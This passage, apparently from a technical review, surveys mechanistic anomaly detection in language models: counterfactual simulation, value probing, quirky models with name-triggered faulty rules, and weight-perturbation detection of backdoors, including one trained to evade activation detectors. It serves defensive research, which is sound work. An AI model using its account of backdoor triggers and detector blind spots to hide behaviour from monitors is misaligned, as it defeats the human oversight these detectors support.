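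Liu and Chen (2026) found a similar problem in language models in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*. They added hidden pathways to four models with 124 million to 7 billion weights. The pathways are inactive on every ordinary test sentence, but some interventions activate them and produce the predicted answer through them. Liu and Chen switched the pathways off to identify exactly which successful interventions had depended on them.

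They then checked whether distance from ordinary activations could identify those interventions. They scored each distance measure by AUC-ROC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen abnormal case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so the interventions that used a hidden pathway tended to be closer to ordinary activations than those that worked properly. This may be because a small change can switch the model's answer through a hidden pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one.

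### Counterfactual simulation

Huang and colleagues developed counterfactual simulation, a version of the swap test for one input at a time. The new input is always the source, and the bases are trusted inputs that the model answers correctly.

In the IOI task, the variable is the position of the name to output. Suppose the model reads that Li Bai and Du Fu were at work and Du Fu gave a book to somebody, and it answers "Li Bai", the first name. We copy the variable's activation into the run on "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to". The model normally answers "Mary", but if the activation encodes "first name", it should now answer "John". We repeat this with other trusted sentences and use the share of successful swaps as the score.

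The averaging has a justification in probability. Let v be the variable's value on the new input and b the background, meaning everything else in the activations at that point. We want the probability of an output y given v, whatever the background:

> P(y | v) = Σ P(y | v, b) × P(b | v), summed over all backgrounds b

The background comes from a trusted base that we chose without regard to the new input, so it doesn't depend on v, and P(b | v) is simply P(b). The sum is then an average over backgrounds, which we can estimate from K trusted runs:

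> score = (1/K) × Σ p(yᵢ | bᵢ, site ← new input)

Here yᵢ is the output that the high-level model predicts for base i after the swap. To compute the score, Huang and colleagues either average the log-probabilities of the first few words or word pieces of yᵢ, or extract the answer from the model's output and count how often it matches yᵢ. The second version is the interchange intervention accuracy of a single source, and it requires rules for finding the answer in the text.

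To predict the output, we also need to know what value the variable should have on the new input. If the high-level model can compute this value, it can usually compute the right answer too, and we could check the model's answer directly. It is more useful to infer the value from the model's own answer, as in the Li Bai example. The test then measures whether the variable accounts for that answer. If the site clearly encodes the wrong position, the swaps will succeed and the test can miss the error.

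#### What one input can reveal

Suppose we trust the two-context network only on inputs from context A, and one input arrives from context B. The network answers correctly in both contexts. The table gives the share of successful swaps for each possible input, using all eight trusted inputs.

| New input (o1, o2, o3) | Its value copied into trusted runs | Trusted values copied into its run |
|---|---|---|
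| (0, 0, 0) | 100% | 75% |
| (0, 0, 1) | 50% | 25% |
| (0, 1, 0) | 100% | 100% |
| (0, 1, 1) | 50% | 25% |
| (1, 0, 0) | 50% | 75% |
| (1, 0, 1) | 50% | 25% |
| (1, 1, 0) | 100% | 100% |
| (1, 1, 1) | 100% | 25% |

Any input from context A would score 100% in both columns, so a lower score shows that the model used the other mechanism. Counterfactual simulation, in the middle column, detects four of the eight inputs. It misses the other four because o1 OR o3 equals o1 AND o2 on them, so the site holds the expected value. Swapping in the opposite direction detects two more. The remaining two, (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0), pass both tests. When o2 is true and o3 is false, both mechanisms copy o1 into the site and then copy the site to the output, so no swap at that site can distinguish them.

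Huang and colleagues swap only from the new input into trusted runs. Swapping in the opposite direction as well would roughly double the amount of computation, which is already large. A language model needs about one forward pass (one run through all its layers) for each word piece it writes. With K trusted runs and an answer of N pieces, counterfactual simulation needs about N × K passes. The price-range task used 98 pieces, so 16 trusted runs, the number Campos and colleagues used for judging code, would take 1,568 passes.

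### Value probing

Value probing takes less compute and needs no swaps once researchers have located the variable. They train a linear classifier on trusted inputs to read the variable's value from its subspace. For a new input, the score is the classifier's probability for the most likely value. If the activation lies between two values, such as "first name" and "second name", the score is low. The model's run can stop once it has computed the variable, so Huang and colleagues estimate that the method takes about half the compute of an ordinary run.

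They also expected low scores for activations far outside the trusted range, but a linear classifier often gives high ones there. The small network from earlier stores false and true as 0 and 1 on trusted inputs but as 10 and 11 on shifted ones. A classifier trained on the trusted inputs would put the boundary near 0.5 and classify both 10 and 11 as "true" with near certainty.

### Predicting wrong answers

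Huang and colleagues tested both methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with five tasks: IOI, price ranges, naming a city's country, multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, and following an instruction to pretend not to know Harry Potter. Each task had two shifts, such as a different currency or added typing errors. They located the variables with DAS, using only inputs that the model answered correctly. Half of the model's answers in the test sets were right. The AUC-ROC is the probability that a right answer gets a higher score than a wrong one.

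Counterfactual simulation was the best method on eight of the ten shifts, and its average AUC-ROC was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. On IOI prompts with the names of ancient Chinese poets, it scored 0.997, while the model's confidence (the probability it gives to its own answer) scored at most 0.767. On prompts with prices in another currency, the scores were 0.856 and 0.631.

Counterfactual simulation had the largest advantage over confidence when the shift reduced the model's accuracy most. In one experiment, the prompt began with two example cities from a single country. With examples from Vietnam, the model named the right country 89% of the time, and confidence and counterfactual simulation predicted its errors equally well, both scoring 0.93. With examples from Suriname, the model's accuracy fell to 72%, and the best confidence measure scored only 0.74 at predicting errors,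 while counterfactual simulation still scored 0.93.

MMLU was harder. Questions about algebra and international law have little in common except their format, so the high-level model covers only the position of the chosen option. Counterfactual simulation scored 0.785 on the ordinary questions, compared with 0.810 for confidence. When the experimenters added a distracting fifth option, counterfactual simulation scored 0.810 and confidence scored 0.770. On longer Harry Potter passages, the scores were 0.860 for counterfactual simulation and 0.931 for confidence.

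Value probing was seldom competitive. It reached 0.870 on price questions with typing errors but only 0.611 on IOI with poets' names.

Sites with a higher interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) generally predicted errors better, but this relationship disappeared as IIA approached 100%. Some sites in early layers had a high IIA but predicted errors poorly on shifted inputs. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these early values easily, whether or not it later makes a mistake. A site that is good for verifying an algorithm can therefore be poor for detecting failures. Campos and colleagues make a similar distinction for a model that judges code. IIA measures whether a subspace controls the model's verdict, but the verdict may still be a poor guide to whether the code is correct.

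### Right answers reached another way

These scores measure how well the methods predict wrong answers, but an anomaly can be a right answer that the model reached through a different mechanism. If the model correctly completes a sentence about Mary and John from memory, flagging it would lower a detector's score. A wrong answer can also come from the normal mechanism.

The results still provide weak evidence that counterfactual simulation could detect anomalies. The method never uses examples of wrong answers, so it must be responding to some departure from how the model handles trusted inputs. In these tests, the departures usually came with errors. To test whether the method also detects departures that still produce the right answer, we would need a model known to have two mechanisms that give the same answer.

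#### Quirky models

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, used models of this kind. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when a prompt contains a name from one set, such as Alice, and to follow a faulty rule when it contains a name from another set, such as Bob. In one arithmetic task, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of every sum, so 12 + 14 becomes 36. Asked whether 12 + 14 = 27, both characters rightly say no, Alice because the sum is 26 and Bob because his rule gives 36.

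Johnston and colleagues trained the detectors on easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, then tested them on hard questions with new names of both kinds. The best detector that scored inputs one at a time had an average AUC-ROC of 0.852 on Mistral and 0.762 on Llama. On questions where the two rules give the same answer, these detectors scored 0.860 and 0.763, so they did not depend on the answer being wrong.

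The averages hide large differences between tasks. The best detectors were almost perfect on arithmetic, but the average detector was no better than guessing on either model when the task was to judge the sentiment of a text. No detector worked well on every task.

None of these detectors used interchange interventions. Most compared an input's activations with those on trusted inputs. Others estimated how much replacing each attention head's output with its average would change the answer. In EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, an earlier report from the same research group, methods using these estimates did not consistently beat methods using only activations. Scoring whole batches of inputs also worked better than scoring them one at a time.

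A detector could also succeed on quirky models by recognizing the character instead of the mechanism. Johnston and colleagues introduced the extra names for this reason, and the names made detection harder on most tasks on Mistral. The remaining success could come from a general difference between Alice-like and Bob-like names.

#### Comparing responses to small changes in the weights

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, compare inputs by altering the model's weights instead of using its activations. They make many copies of the model, each with slightly different weights, and record how well each copy predicts the original model's output on each input. If two inputs rely on the same mechanism, the changes that worsen the predictions for one should also worsen them for the other. A new input is suspicious if its results don't rise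 and fall with those of the trusted inputs.

The method was tested mainly on backdoors, which are responses trained into a model to appear only after a certain trigger. In one language model, the trigger was a user biography that described a software engineer. The method detected these inputs with an AUC-ROC of 0.982, compared with 0.761 for the best detector based on activations. Against a backdoor trained to evade activation detectors, the scores were 1.000 and 0.910. On image models, the method scored 0.93 on a measure that combines blocked attacks with lost accuracy, compared with 0.83 for the next best method.

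Backdoors change the output, so these results again concern bad answers. Keenan and colleagues also tested their method on the quirky arithmetic task, where it perfectly separated Alice's inputs from Bob's, even among inputs with the same output. But they used only the two original names, so the method may have responded to the name. The perfect score also came from a version that compares all the test inputs with each other, which isn't possible with a single input.

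#### A benchmark that uses swaps

Liu and Chen used interchange interventions and DAS, but they aimed to flag misleading interventions, not unusual inputs. Their detector follows the effect of a swap into later layers. It limits each later neuron to the range of values that neuron has on ordinary inputs with the same output, then measures how much of the model's preference for its answer disappears. A large drop means the answer depended on abnormal activity.

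This detector scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal ranges. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, it scored between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A version that also checks combinations raised these scores to between 0.73 and 0.85 in most cases, but scored 0.48 on the "he" or "she" task in the largest model.

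One could apply the same check to a new input, using trusted runs to set the normal ranges. Liu and Chen did not test this, and none of these benchmarks used swaps to flag ordinary inputs.

#### Setting an alarm threshold

A high AUC-ROC doesn't guarantee a usable alarm, because anomalies may be very rare. Keenan and colleagues suggest that one could set the threshold so that 5% of trusted inputs trigger the alarm. If one input in 10,000 is abnormal, a detector that catches it will also raise about 500 false alarms.

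They propose using a fast detector first and a slower one on whatever it flags. Their method takes about 12 seconds per input on a model with 2 billion weights, compared with 0.1 seconds for detectors based on activations, so rechecking 500 inputs would take an hour and 40 minutes. Counterfactual simulation could also serve as the second check, but only for tasks with a verified high-level model.
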